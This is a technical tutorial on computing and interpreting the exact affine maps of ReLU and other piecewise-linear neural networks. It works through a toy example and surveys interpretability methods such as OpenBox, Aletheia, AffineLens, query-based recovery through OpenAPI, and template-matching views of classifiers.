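# Exact affine maps of piecewise-linear neural networks: computing them, using them and judging what they explain

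## What a piecewise-linear network computes

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, into one or more output numbers. It works in layers, each computing new numbers from those of the previous layer. In a piecewise-linear network, every layer uses only operations whose graphs are made of straight or flat pieces.

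For almost any input to a piecewise-linear network, a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant gives the network's output exactly. The same formula holds for every other input in a surrounding region with flat sides, and another formula of the same kind applies across each side. Each formula is the *exact affine map* of its region, and anyone who has the network's parameters can compute it. The map correctly describes what the network does near one input, but how much it explains is harder to judge. A network can have an enormous number of regions, and a person may not be able to understand a weighted sum of many thousands of pixel values.

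### Weights, biases and gates

A network is made of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, its *bias*. The result is the unit's *pre-activation*. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. From here on, training is over and the weights and biases are fixed.

A weighted sum with no constant, such as 3x1 − 2x2, is *linear* in the strict sense, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Adding a constant, as in 3x1 − 2x2 + 5, makes the function *affine*. With one input, both graphs are straight lines, but only the linear one has to pass through the origin. Many papers use "linear" for both, so a "linear region" is a region where a function is affine. The constant is part of the output, so anyone who credits the output to the inputs has to account for the constant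 too.

A composition of affine functions is itself affine. For example, substituting u = 3x + 1 into 2u − 5 gives 6x − 3. A hundred layers of weighted sums are therefore equivalent to one, so a network needs a nonlinear step between its layers. The most widely used is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, according to the survey *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(u) = max(0, u).

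A ReLU can also be written as its pre-activation u multiplied by 1 or 0, and most of this subject uses this form. The factor is an indicator, equal to 1 when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 1 × 3 = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0 × (−2) = 0. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) wrote it this way in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*. We call this factor the *gate*, and a unit is on when its gate is 1 and off when its gate is 0. At u = 0 the output is zero with either gate, and by convention the unit counts as off.

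A ReLU is not linear because its gate depends on the input. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) is 3, while ReLU(3 − 3) is 0. But if a small change to the input flips no gate in the network, every ReLU multiplies by a constant, so every layer is affine, and a chain of affine layers is affine. This holds for any depth and width. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) noted in passing that the only nonlinearity lies in which units are active, and that on that active subset the output is a linear function of the input. It described the network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters.

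Other piecewise-linear operations fit the same scheme:

- A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of 0, so its gate takes the values 1 and, say, 0.01.
- Max-pooling passes on the largest number in a group, which amounts to a gate of 1 for the largest and 0 for the rest.
- Convolution, the standard operation in image networks, is a linear map whose weights follow a restricted pattern, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, and it needs no gate at all.

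*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) covers activation functions with any finite number of straight pieces by recording which piece each unit uses. The exact argument does not apply to smooth activation functions or to parts of the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. Balestriero and colleagues say that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although transformers contain networks of the kind they study.

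A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because the exponential is nonlinear, exact affine statements hold for the logits but not the probabilities. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) compares this to logistic regression, which is also linear until a final nonlinear step. Working with logits loses little when the question is which class the network chooses, because the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

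The *gradient* of an output is the list of rates at which it changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. For 3x1 − 2x2 + 5, the gradient is (3, −2) at every point. In a piecewise-linear network, the gradient stays constant as long as the gates do, and it can jump when one of them flips.

### A network small enough to do by hand

The following network has two inputs, two layers of two ReLU units, and one output f, which is a logit. It serves as the example throughout.

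- Layer 1: z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2, followed by h = ReLU(z).
- Layer 2: s1 = 2h1 − h2 and s2 = h1 + h2 − 4, followed by a = ReLU(s).
- Output: f = a1 − 2a2 + 0.5.

The letters z and s stand for pre-activations, h and a for what comes out of the ReLUs. The biases are −1 and 0 in the first layer, 0 and −4 in the second, and 0.5 at the output. Running a network from input to output is a *forward pass*. Here is the pass for the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1:

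| Unit | Pre-activation | Gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | z1 = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 1 (on) | h1 = 2 |
| Layer 1, second | z2 = 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 (on) | h2 = 1 |
| Layer 2, first | s1 = 2·2 − 1 = 3 | 1 (on) | a1 = 3 |
| Layer 2, second | s2 = 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 | 0 (off) | a2 = 0 |

The output is f = 3 − 2·0 + 0.5 = 3.5.

The column of gates, written (on, on; on, off) with a semicolon between layers, is the network's *activation pattern* at this input. The term comes from *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016). An *activation region* is the set of inputs that share one pattern. Within a region, the output equals a fixed *slope* times the input plus a fixed *offset*. If the network has one output, the slope is the gradient in that region, a list with one number per input coordinate. If it has several outputs, the slope is a matrix with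 one such list per row.

### The picture in the plane

Since the example has two inputs, its regions fit on a sheet of paper, with x1 running to the right and x2 upward.

The first unit of layer 1 switches on or off along the line x1 + x2 = 1, and the second along x1 = x2. The two lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the input plane into four wedges. Both units are on in the right-hand wedge, which contains the point (2, 1). Only the first is on in the top wedge, only the second is on in the bottom wedge, and neither is on in the left wedge.

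The second unit of layer 2 has s2 = h1 + h2 − 4. In the right wedge, h1 + h2 = 2x1 − 1, so the unit switches along the vertical line x1 = 2.5. In the top wedge, h2 is zero and the unit switches along x1 + x2 = 5. In the bottom wedge, h1 is zero and the unit switches along x1 − x2 = 4. In the left wedge, the unit is always off. The three pieces form one connected boundary, whose vertical piece runs from (2.5, −1.5) to (2.5, 2.5). At each end of that piece, where it meets a first-layer line, the boundary turns 45 degrees toward the left side of the sheet and continues off the edge.

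Lines from later layers generally bend in this way. Raghu and colleagues drew the same kind of picture for a network with three layers of four units. The second layer's lines bend where they meet the first layer's, and the third layer's lines can bend where they meet either. With three inputs the lines become planes, and with more they become hyperplanes, their flat equivalents in higher dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call the bent versions "bent hyperplanes" in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

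The remaining unit, the first of layer 2, adds one new ray. It starts at the crossing point (0.5, 0.5) and runs through (2, 0), inside the right-hand wedge. Elsewhere, this unit changes state only on lines already in the drawing.

There are nine pieces: four in the right wedge, two each in the top and bottom wedges, and the whole left wedge. The piece that contains (2, 1) is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, −1/6). Four on/off units have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, so seven of them never occur. A similar toy network in Sudjianto and colleagues, with two inputs and six ReLU units, has 64 possible patterns but only 22 regions.

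All nine pieces are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points of a piece stays inside it. Each first-layer gate imposes one linear inequality on the input. With those gates fixed, the second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so its gates also impose linear inequalities, and the same holds for every later layer. Each piece is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, and any such set is convex. Such sets are usually called polytopes, although strictly a polytope is bounded and some of these regions are not.

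The literature also uses the term *linear region*, which is easily confused with activation region. In the example, the second layer is completely off in three neighboring activation regions, so the output in all three is 0.5. The nine activation regions therefore yield only seven different affine functions. The three neighbors merge into one linear region, which isn't convex because f is 0.5 at (0, 1) and at (2, 0) but 1.0 at the midpoint (1, 0.5). Hanin and Rolnick describe this case, in which ReLUs zero out a layer, and criticize much of the literature for ignoring the difference between the two kinds of region. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions in common use. One of their networks, with two inputs and six ReLU units, has seven regions under one definition and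 three under another. The activation region is the convenient choice for reading off an affine map, because the gates at a single input are enough to identify the region.

### From counting regions to explaining outputs

The study of these regions began when Pascanu and colleagues asked whether a deep network can represent more complicated functions than a shallow one with the same number of units. They measured complexity by the number of linear pieces. For one hidden layer over two inputs, this is the number of regions that lines cut a plane into. Suppose the plane has m lines, no two parallel and no three through one point. A new line that keeps to these conditions crosses all m lines, which divide it into m + 1 segments. Each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions. An empty plane is one region, so m lines make m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1 regions. Two lines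 make the four wedges above.

Further layers can create many more regions, because one layer can map several parts of the input space onto the same values, and whatever the next layer does to those values then happens in each of those parts. Montúfar and colleagues showed that with suitable weights the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. It cannot exceed 2 to the power of the number of ReLU units, which is the number of possible patterns of active and inactive units. Exponential growth requires special weights, though, and the networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained had far fewer regions than the maximum.

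Explanation was at first a secondary use of the maps. In an appendix to the same 2014 paper, Montúfar and colleagues trained a network to recognize facial expressions, computed the affine map of individual units for given photographs, and displayed the slopes as images to see which pattern each unit responded to. By 2018, researchers were computing the maps specifically to explain networks. Chu and colleagues objected that the usual explanation methods, which imitate a network with a simpler model or test it with small changes to an input, do not guarantee an accurate description of the network's behavior. They proposed computing the linear classifier that the network itself applies to an input. Sudjianto and colleagues, some of them at the bank Wells Fargo, built a software toolkit on the same principle and tried it on credit risk in home lending.

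This change of purpose also makes the computation far easier, because explaining one output requires only the region that contains the input, and a single forward pass identifies that region. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting all the linear regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, so no fast general method exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard, so that problem almost certainly has no fast general method either.

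The practical questions are what you can learn from a trained network's exact map at a given input, and over what range of inputs those conclusions hold.

The example shows why the second half of the question matters. At (2, 1), f = 3.5. As x1 increases from there, the output rises by 1 per unit of x1, reaching 3.6 at x1 = 2.1 and 4.0 at x1 = 2.5. At that rate it would be 4.5 at (3, 1), but the network's actual output there is 2.5. The last gate opens at x1 = 2.5, so a2 enters the output with its weight of −2, and further increases in x1 lower the output by 3 per unit.

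## Computing the exact affine map for one input

One forward pass determines the state of every gate at a given input. Multiplying matrices then gives the exact affine map, and the intermediate products also give the boundaries of the region where the map holds.

A fully connected ReLU network with L hidden layers has weight matrices W(0) to W(L) and bias vectors b(0) to b(L). The first hidden layer uses W(0) and b(0), and the output layer uses W(L) and b(L).

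### From gates to slope and offset

1. Run the forward pass and keep the pre-activations of every hidden layer.
2. Record each unit's gate, 1 or 0.
3. For each hidden layer k, build a square matrix D(k) with the layer's gates along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the pre-activations by D(k) has the same effect as the layer's ReLUs had in the forward pass.
4. For the slope, multiply everything in order: W(L) D(L) W(L−1) ⋯ W(1) D(1) W(0).
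5. For the offset, carry each bias vector through the layers above it and add up the results: b(L) + W(L) D(L) b(L−1) + W(L) D(L) W(L−1) D(L−1) b(L−2) + ⋯, down to the term for b(0).

Sudjianto and colleagues state both formulas as a theorem. The derivation only substitutes each layer's formula into the next, so it involves no approximation.

In the example network at (2, 1), both first-layer units are on and only the first unit of layer 2 is on. That makes D(1) = [1 0; 0 1] and D(2) = [1 0; 0 0], with a semicolon between rows. The slope is

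[1 −2] [1 0; 0 0] [2 −1; 1 1] [1 0; 0 1] [1 1; 1 −1] = [1 3].

The output bias contributes 0.5 to the offset. The second-layer biases contribute nothing, because one is 0 and the other, −4, belongs to a unit that is off. The first-layer biases, −1 and 0, reach the output with weights 2 and −1, so they contribute −2. The total offset is −1.5, and the map is f = x1 + 3x2 − 1.5. At (2, 1) it gives 3.5, the same as the forward pass.

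The same calculation also works one layer at a time. Start with M(1) = W(0) and c(1) = b(0), then repeat

M(k+1) = W(k) D(k) M(k) and c(k+1) = W(k) D(k) c(k) + b(k).

M(k)x + c(k) gives the pre-activations of layer k as functions of the original input x, so M(L+1) and c(L+1) are the slope and offset of the whole network. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves the product formula from this recursion. The recursion is more useful than the product alone because it also produces the intermediate maps, which give the region's inequalities.

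If you only want the slope, you don't need to build any of these matrices. The slope is the gradient of a logit at x, which you can get from automatic differentiation, the method deep-learning libraries use to compute gradients for training. It multiplies the matrices starting from the output, so it carries a single row of numbers through the layers and takes about as much compute as one or two more forward passes. The recursion starts from the input and carries one column per input feature, which means 784 columns for a 784-pixel image. The offset is f(x) minus the slope times x, which in the example is 3.5 − (1·2 + 3·1) = −1.5.

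The affine map's weights are the gradient of the logit, not of the probability. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) object in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* that gradient methods give different weights to inputs in the same region. This is true of the probability's gradient, but the logit's gradient is the same throughout a region.

### The inequalities that bound the region

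Each unit switches where its pre-activation is zero, and the recursion has already expressed every pre-activation in terms of the input. In the example:

| Unit | Pre-activation near (2, 1) | Gate | Condition for keeping that gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | x1 + x2 − 1 | on | x1 + x2 > 1 |
| Layer 1, second | x1 − x2 | on | x1 > x2 |
| Layer 2, first | x1 + 3x2 − 2 | on | x1 + 3x2 > 2 |
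| Layer 2, second | 2x1 − 5 | off | x1 ≤ 2.5 |

The last condition allows equality because a unit at exactly zero counts as off.

These conditions describe the region completely, even though the second-layer formulas are valid only where the first-layer gates match. Suppose an input satisfies every condition. The first-layer formulas hold for all inputs, so its first-layer gates match. The second-layer formulas therefore hold for it, so its second-layer gates match too, and so on up the network. Conversely, all the formulas hold for any input with the same gate pattern, so it satisfies every condition.

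The region is therefore convex. Let p and q be two inputs in the region, and let r = tp + (1 − t)q be a point on the segment between them, with t between 0 and 1. An affine function g satisfies g(r) = t·g(p) + (1 − t)·g(q). If g is positive at both p and q, it is positive at r, and if it is zero or negative at both, it is zero or negative at r. So r satisfies all the region's conditions, and the whole segment lies in the region.

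A ReLU network gives one inequality per hidden unit, but some of them may be redundant. The example has four inequalities, yet its region is a triangle. Adding half of x1 + 3x2 > 2 to half of x1 − x2 > 0 gives x1 + x2 > 1, so the first condition in the table follows from the second and third. The first unit therefore cannot switch off before one of the others switches.

### Other layers, boundary points and softmax

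A leaky ReLU changes only the diagonal entries of D(k), which become 1 for positive inputs and the small constant for negative ones. Some activation functions have pieces that don't pass through the origin, such as the flat top of a ReLU capped at 6, which has slope 0 and intercept 6. For these functions, Chu and colleagues put the slope of the current piece into the product, carry its intercept through the later layers and add the result to the offset.

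For max-pooling, the gate matrix has one row per group, with a 1 in the position of the largest value. Each row adds the conditions that this value is at least as large as each of the others in its group. These are linear inequalities, so the region is still convex.

Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used max-pooling to trace a classifier's weights back to phrases. Their network applies 150 filters to the one-, two- and three-word sequences in a Yelp review, keeps each filter's largest response, and passes these to a ReLU classifier with 30 hidden units. They computed the classifier's affine map and looked up which word sequence had produced each of the largest responses. The map's slopes are weights on filter responses, so getting weights on the numbers that encode the words would also have required multiplying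 by the filters.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Suppose the recursion has reached Mx + c at the start of the block, and the block, with its gates fixed, turns u into Pu + q. After the connection the slope is M + PM and the offset is c + Pc + q.

Batch normalization rescales values using a mean and variance. During training, it computes these from the current batch, so the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. At inference, the layer uses stored values, which makes it affine, and Wei and colleagues treat it that way. If the software is still in training mode, an input has no fixed affine map.

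At a point on a boundary, at least one pre-activation is zero. The network is continuous, so the maps on the two sides give the same output there, but their slopes can differ. In the example, the map to the right of x1 = 2.5 is f = −3x1 + 3x2 + 8.5, which also gives 4.0 at (2.5, 1).

Wei and colleagues set such points aside because they have zero volume, so a randomly drawn point almost never lands on one. But real inputs are not drawn this way, and a convolution with zero bias has a pre-activation of exactly zero on a completely black patch of an image. Counting a unit at zero as off can then produce a slope that belongs to no neighboring region. For example, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u everywhere, so its slope is 1, but at u = 0 both gates count as off and the product formula gives 0. Moving the input slightly, or computing the maps on both sides, avoids the problem.

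With several classes, the slope has one row per class. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The decision therefore depends only on differences between rows. A pixel with the same large weight in every row has no influence on the choice, although Chu and colleagues read each class's row as the features that decide for that class.

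Cong and colleagues instead subtract each rival class's row from the chosen class's row and average the results. Subtracting removes whatever the rows share, but averaging can hide a feature that favors the chosen class over one rival and favors another rival over the chosen class. The difference between the coat and pullover rows is the right one for explaining why the network chose coat over pullover.

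### From one input to a whole data set

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, repeats this calculation over a training set. It runs each example through the network and records the example's *configuration*, which for a ReLU network is the activation pattern. OpenBox computes and stores the affine map and the region's inequalities only when the configuration is new, because examples with the same configuration share a map. Later inputs can add to the stored maps in the same way.

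Chu and colleagues measure the amount of computation by counting multiplications. By their formulas, one of their image networks needs about 6,300 multiplications to find a configuration and about 15,700 more to compute its maps. If the sizes of the hidden layers are fixed, the total grows at most in proportion to the number of examples times the number of input features.

The inequalities can serve as a second kind of explanation. The slope shows how the network scores inputs within a region, and the input coefficients in each inequality, called *polytope boundary features*, show why an input falls in that region. For an image classifier, these coefficients can be displayed as pictures. Chu and colleagues first remove redundant inequalities with a method due to Caron, which leaves fewer to read. In one network, trained with sparse, non-negative weights to tell ankle boots from bags, two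 inequalities were enough to bound the region that contained nearly all the training images. One had coefficients resembling an ankle boot and the other a bag.

The networks without those constraints had far fewer configurations than the theoretical maximum. The two image tasks come from Fashion-MNIST, a public set of small grayscale pictures of clothing.

| Task | Layer sizes, input to output | Hidden units | Configurations found | Configurations possible |
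|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in a plane | 2, 4, 16, 2, 2 | 22 | 266 | 2²² = 4,194,304 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 784, 8, 2, 2 | 10 | 78 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Coats and pullovers | 784, 8, 2, 2 | 10 | 23 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

These networks are tiny, so the counts are weak evidence about networks of practical size. They also include only the regions that training examples reached, not all that exist. Chu and colleagues attribute the low counts to correlations between units in successive layers, but that can't be the whole reason for the image networks. Eight first-layer units with 784 inputs divide the full input space into 2⁸ = 256 regions by themselves, unless one unit's weights are a combination of the others'. The 8,000 training images in each task reached far fewer because pictures of clothing occupy a small part of that space.

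Aletheia, the toolkit of Sudjianto and colleagues, does the same for tabular data, where each input is a row of named quantities such as a credit score or a loan-to-value ratio. The first step, which they call *unwrapping*, collects the activation patterns of the training examples and computes a local linear model for each pattern. The toolkit then plots the coefficients of many local models side by side, so an analyst can check, for example, whether a higher credit score lowers the predicted risk of default in every region, as a bank would expect.

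Unwrapping can produce too many models to inspect. A network with four hidden layers of 40 units, trained on a credit data set from the scoring company FICO, yielded 7,423 local models for about 7,900 training rows. Most of these models covered either a single row or rows of a single class.

Aletheia merges neighboring regions whose slopes and offsets are similar, counting regions as neighbors if the averages of their training examples lie close together. It then attaches small groups to the nearest large one and fits a new linear or logistic regression to the examples in each group. In a home-lending study of a network with two hidden layers of five units, merging reduced 62 regions to three, and the area under the ROC curve on test data rose from 0.832 to 0.839. This area is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

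On the FICO data, merging left a single group, so an ordinary logistic regression did as well as the network. Merging worked less well on a synthetic task with two concentric circles, where the same measure fell from 0.917 to 0.872, averaged over 100 runs.

Merging replaces the network's own maps with new regressions. These fit the recorded outcomes rather than the network's outputs, so they can disagree with the network on any given case. The p-values and confidence intervals from tests on the merged models apply to these regressions, not to the network, though Sudjianto and colleagues describe the tests they run as an exact form of interpretation. A bank can explain its decisions with the three merged models if it adopts them in place of the network. Otherwise, it needs the unmerged maps.

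Another option is to train the network to have fewer regions. Zhao and colleagues penalized the size of their text classifier's weights, which pushes many of them to zero. A mild penalty cut the number of local models from 621 to 25. A stronger one cut it to six, with the same accuracy on test reviews (0.907) as no penalty. The maps are still exact, but they describe the network trained with the penalty rather than the original one.

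Both OpenBox and Aletheia miss any region that contains no example. AffineLens, a 2026 tool by Wei and colleagues, finds every region inside a bounded part of the input space. It works layer by layer. Within a known region, it uses linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear inequalities, to find which units of the next layer can switch. It then crosses each boundary into the neighboring piece and repeats until it finds no new pieces. This search reaches every piece because a straight line between any two points in a convex region crosses only finitely many boundaries.

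The computation required rises steeply with the number of input dimensions. Wei and colleagues use a bound under which a layer of 40 units can cut a region into at most 821 pieces with two input dimensions and about 1.2 billion with ten. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) describes a similar exhaustive search and reports experiments on networks with two input dimensions. Stargalla and colleagues cite another exact tool, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (2025), for learned control systems. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the same maps in verification, which aims to prove a property for every possible input.

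The importance scores in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) also require all the regions, because each score is a sum over every piece of the network. Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive an exact formula for the scores, but their software estimates them by sampling or on a grid.

### Recovering the map from queries alone

Companies often let users query a model without giving them its parameters. Cong and colleagues showed that the probabilities it returns are enough to recover the map, up to what softmax hides. Within one region, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of classes c and c′ is

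ln(y_c / y_c′) = D·x + B,

where D is the difference between the two classes' rows of the slope and B is the difference between their offsets. With d input features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries inside the region determine them. The difficulty is that the user can't see where the region ends.

Suppose a service runs the example network and returns a probability whose log-odds are f. Querying (2, 1), (2.2, 1.4) and (2.8, 0.6) gives log-odds of 3.5, 4.9 and 1.9. The only affine function that fits these values is −0.2x1 + 3.6x2 + 0.3, but its x1 coefficient has the wrong sign because the third point lies across the boundary at x1 = 2.5. The user can't detect the error from the fit, because the three equations in three unknowns have a solution anyway. Cong and colleagues prove that if any sampled point has a different map from the original input, then with probability 1 the solution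 is wrong for at least one pair of classes.

The OpenAPI method adds one more query. At (1.6, 0.8) the true log-odds are 2.5, but the fitted function gives 2.86, so the four equations have no common solution. OpenAPI then halves the width of the cube it samples from and tries again. In the example, the first cube is a square that extends 1 unit from (2, 1) in each direction. The second extends half a unit and fits inside the triangle, so the four equations must agree, and solving them gives x1 + 3x2 − 1.5.

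The extra equation is a reliable test because a random point with a different map satisfies it only if the point lies on one particular hyperplane, which has probability zero. The same reasoning applies to any piecewise-linear classifier. Cong and colleagues also ran the method on decision trees with a logistic regression at each leaf.

For images of 784 pixels, each round takes 785 new queries, and OpenAPI always finished in fewer than 20 rounds. Explaining one prediction can take up to about 15,000 queries, which could be expensive on a paid service. OpenAPI can also fail for an input exactly on a boundary, because every cube around it crosses that boundary.

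Rounding is a more common obstacle. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but a service may return only a few decimal places, which makes the equations slightly inconsistent even inside one region. When one probability is very close to 1, the smaller one may round to zero, and its logarithm is then undefined. Chu and colleagues' networks for ankle boots and bags gave most images a probability close to 0 or 1, where rounding is most harmful.

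*Navigating the Deep* (2025) addresses the harder task of extracting a whole network from queries. It relies on the same product of weight and gate matrices, and on that product being identical for any two inputs in the same region.

### Checking the result

The first check is to apply the map to the input and compare the result with the network's logit. Chu and colleagues did this with probabilities instead of logits for 600 test images in each of their two clothing tasks, and the predictions matched on all of them. The check is useful only if the offset comes from the bias formula, because an offset obtained by subtraction makes the map agree with the network at that input even if the slope is wrong.

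A better test compares the map with the forward pass at a second point in the same region. Moving a short distance from the input in a random direction gives such a point, provided the activation pattern doesn't change. At (1.5, 1) the example network has the same gates as at (2, 1), and both the map and the forward pass give 3.0. If the pattern is the same but the values differ by more than rounding error, the calculation has left something out. Likely causes are a smooth activation function, batch normalization in training mode, or dropout, a training technique that switches units off at random. A random direction will almost always reveal a wrong slope, for the same reason that OpenAPI's extra query works.

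The map is exact in algebra, but computing it introduces rounding error. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, and a deep network adds up many products, so double precision is sensible. Subtraction is risky when the slope times the input is much larger than the logit, because most of the digits cancel. If a pre-activation is very close to zero, two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get opposite signs for it and report different regions. The smallest pre-activation in the example has a magnitude of 1, so its pattern is safe. If the smallest is around 10⁻⁷ in single precision, it is sensible to repeat the forward pass in double precision before trusting the gate.

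## Reading the map as a template matched to the input

For an image classifier, you can display a logit's slope as an image of the same size as the input. The logit is the inner product of this image and the input, plus the offset. An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when both lists have large values of the same sign in the same places. In engineering, a *matched filter* detects a known signal in noise by taking the inner product of the data with a stored copy of the signal, called the *template*.

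*Deep Neural Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2017) describes neural networks as template-matching machines of this kind, in which a classifier compares the input with one template per class and the templates depend on the input. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) sets out the theory more fully, starting from splines.

### Networks as max-affine splines

A spline is a function assembled from simple pieces, and in an affine spline every piece is affine. Fitting one to data is usually awkward because you have to choose the boundaries between the pieces as well as the pieces. A *max-affine spline* avoids the problem by taking the maximum of several affine functions:

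s(x) = max over r of (a_r · x + b_r).

The boundaries lie where two functions tie for the maximum, so the slopes a_r and offsets b_r determine them. A max-affine spline is always convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Conversely, every continuous convex function with finitely many affine pieces is a max-affine spline.

A ReLU unit is a max-affine spline with two functions, max(0, w·x + b). A max-pooling unit takes the maximum of the values in its group, and each value is a trivial affine function of the group. Balestriero and Baraniuk describe a whole layer by stacking one max-affine spline per output into a *max-affine spline operator*. For a given input x, each output uses whichever of its functions is largest. If the slopes of those functions are the rows of a matrix A[x] and their offsets are the entries of a vector B[x], the layer's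 output is A[x]x + B[x]. In the first layer of the example network, both units are on at (2, 1), so A[x] = [1 1; 1 −1] and B[x] = (−1, 0). At (1, 3) the second unit is off, so the second row of A[x] is zero.

A network is a composition of these operators and is still piecewise affine, so it can also be written as A[x]x + B[x], which is its exact affine map. But the network is generally not convex. In the example, f is higher at the midpoint between (0, 1) and (2, 0) than at either end. This happens because h2 enters s1 with a weight of −1, and a convex function multiplied by a negative number becomes concave. If no weight after the first layer is negative, the network is convex.

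A convex network is one max-affine spline, so each input gets the affine map that gives it the highest output of all the network's maps. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee this. At (3, 1), for example, the network's output is 2.5, although the map from the region around (2, 1) would give 4.5. Each unit takes the larger of its two functions, but a negative weight in a later layer can make that larger value reduce the network's output. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this greedy template matching, because each layer maximizes its own match and the result may not be the best overall.

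### Regions as clusters

The same formula connects the regions to *vector quantization*, a compression technique that replaces each signal with the closest of a limited set of stored representatives. The squared distance from x to a_r is |x|² − 2a_r·x + |a_r|². Since |x|² is the same for every r, the closest a_r has the largest a_r·x − ½|a_r|². A max-affine spline uses the function with the largest a_r·x + b_r, so it selects the same r if b_r = −½|a_r|² for every r.

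The first unit in the example happens to meet this condition. Its two functions have slopes (0, 0) and (1, 1) and offsets 0 and −1, so it is on for exactly the inputs that are closer to (1, 1) than to the origin. The second unit would need a bias of −1, but its bias is 0. Training doesn't enforce the condition, so in general a unit compares distances shifted by a constant. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk, 2020) relates the regions to power diagrams, which divide space by shifted distances of this kind.

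Balestriero and Baraniuk used this idea to define the distance between two images as the fraction of a layer's gates that differ. In the example, the distance between (2, 1) and (3, 1) is 0 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second. They used this distance to find nearest neighbors in a small network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. In early layers, an image's neighbors shared its colors and shapes, and in later layers they mostly shared its class. The neighbors in the first three layers looked much the same when the network was trained on shuffled labels or not trained at all. Two images that share early gates therefore look alike, but this is poor evidence that the network has learned anything about their class.

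### What a classifier's templates look like

At (2, 1), the example network's template is the slope (1, 3). Its inner product with the input is 5, and adding the offset gives the logit.

Balestriero and Baraniuk displayed templates for CIFAR10 photographs and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the templates for a picture of an airplane, they saw some resemblance to an airplane or to its negative, an "anti-airplane". They concede that the templates can look incoherent, and they rely more on the inner products between template and input, which were high for the correct class.

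One of Balestriero and Baraniuk's own results is a reason for caution about the resemblance. Suppose a network is flexible enough to have any templates at each training input, every input has length 1, and training limits the total size of the templates. They prove that the templates that best fit the labels are then multiples of the input itself, positive for the correct class and negative for the others. With ten classes, the correct class's template is nine times as long as each of the others. In this ideal case, the template for an airplane photograph looks like an airplane because it is a scaled copy of the photograph, so you can't learn from it what airplanes have in common. Real networks only approach this limit, but when Balestriero and Baraniuk compared a small and a large network on MNIST, the large network's templates for the wrong classes pointed more nearly opposite to the template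 for the correct class.

A matched filter is the best detector when the only disturbance is Gaussian noise. Photographs also vary in lighting, position and background, and earlier work on signal detection had suggested using templates at right angles to each other in such cases. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

λ × the sum, over all pairs of different classes, of (w_c · w_c′)²,

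where w_c is the final layer's weight vector for class c and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when all these vectors are orthogonal. Orthogonal weight vectors don't guarantee orthogonal templates, because the earlier layers' matrix can tilt them toward each other.

Balestriero and Baraniuk tested the penalty on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They plot the accuracies but don't give exact numbers. On CIFAR100, the average test accuracy over 15 runs improved as soon as λ was above zero, and on CIFAR10 the penalty also reduced overfitting. The gain is weak evidence for the template account, since the penalty acts only on the last layer and could help for other reasons. For example, they note that orthogonal weights also make the classes' training updates orthogonal.

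### When the offset decides

The logit is the inner product plus an offset, and a large offset can outweigh the inner product. To see how much the offset matters, Balestriero and Baraniuk classified test images twice with the same network, once with the full affine map and once with the templates alone.

| Data set | Network trained with | Accuracy, templates and offset | Accuracy, templates alone |
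|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no biases or batch normalization | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | biases | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | biases and batch normalization | 99.5% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR10 | no biases or batch normalization | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR10 | biases | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR10 | biases and batch normalization | 80.6% | 34.6% |

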